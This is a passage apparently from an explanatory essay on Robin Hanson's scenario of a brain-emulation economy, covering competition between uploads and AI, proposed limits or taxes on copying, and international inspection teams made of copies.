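Selection favours a redesign only if it produces more valuable work from the same resources. Extra speed alone may not achieve this, because running faster takes proportionally more power. There must also be a market for the work. Hanson's scenario assumes that engineers learn to copy human brains before they can build AI of similar ability. So far, AI has advanced further than brain emulation. AI already does a great deal of skilled work, while emulation has progressed only as far as the fly. If AI could do an upload's job more cheaply, the upload could not earn enough to support its copies.

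People who lose the competition for jobs need not become poor. Hanson argues that people who refused to copy themselves could grow richer by owning shares in the firms that lend to uploads. They would be a shrinking part of the population, but they would not have to redesign themselves to survive. However, this would not help people whose only asset was their ability to work.

The argument also assumes uploads may copy themselves freely. If the law allowed each person only one running version, the redesigned group in the example would stay at 1 percent. Dearnaley suggests a weaker rule in which all copies of a person would share one vote, so nobody could gain political power by copying themselves. Hanson would rather tax copies than ban them, and give the money to people who lost out.

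Any of these rules would have to apply almost everywhere to work. Hanson expects a ban in one country to last only until another country develops uploads. Computers would get cheaper in the meantime, so the eventual change would be more sudden and give the first uploads a bigger advantage. Shulman thinks an economy of uploads might double within weeks, so governments that restricted copying could quickly fall behind and abandon their rules.

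He concludes that selection would probably continue unless a global authority could control it. But he thinks superorganisms might make such an authority easier to create. Rival countries could set up joint inspection teams with loyal copies from each side. The teams would report any violation through public channels, then return to their saved states so that no inspector could take military secrets home.
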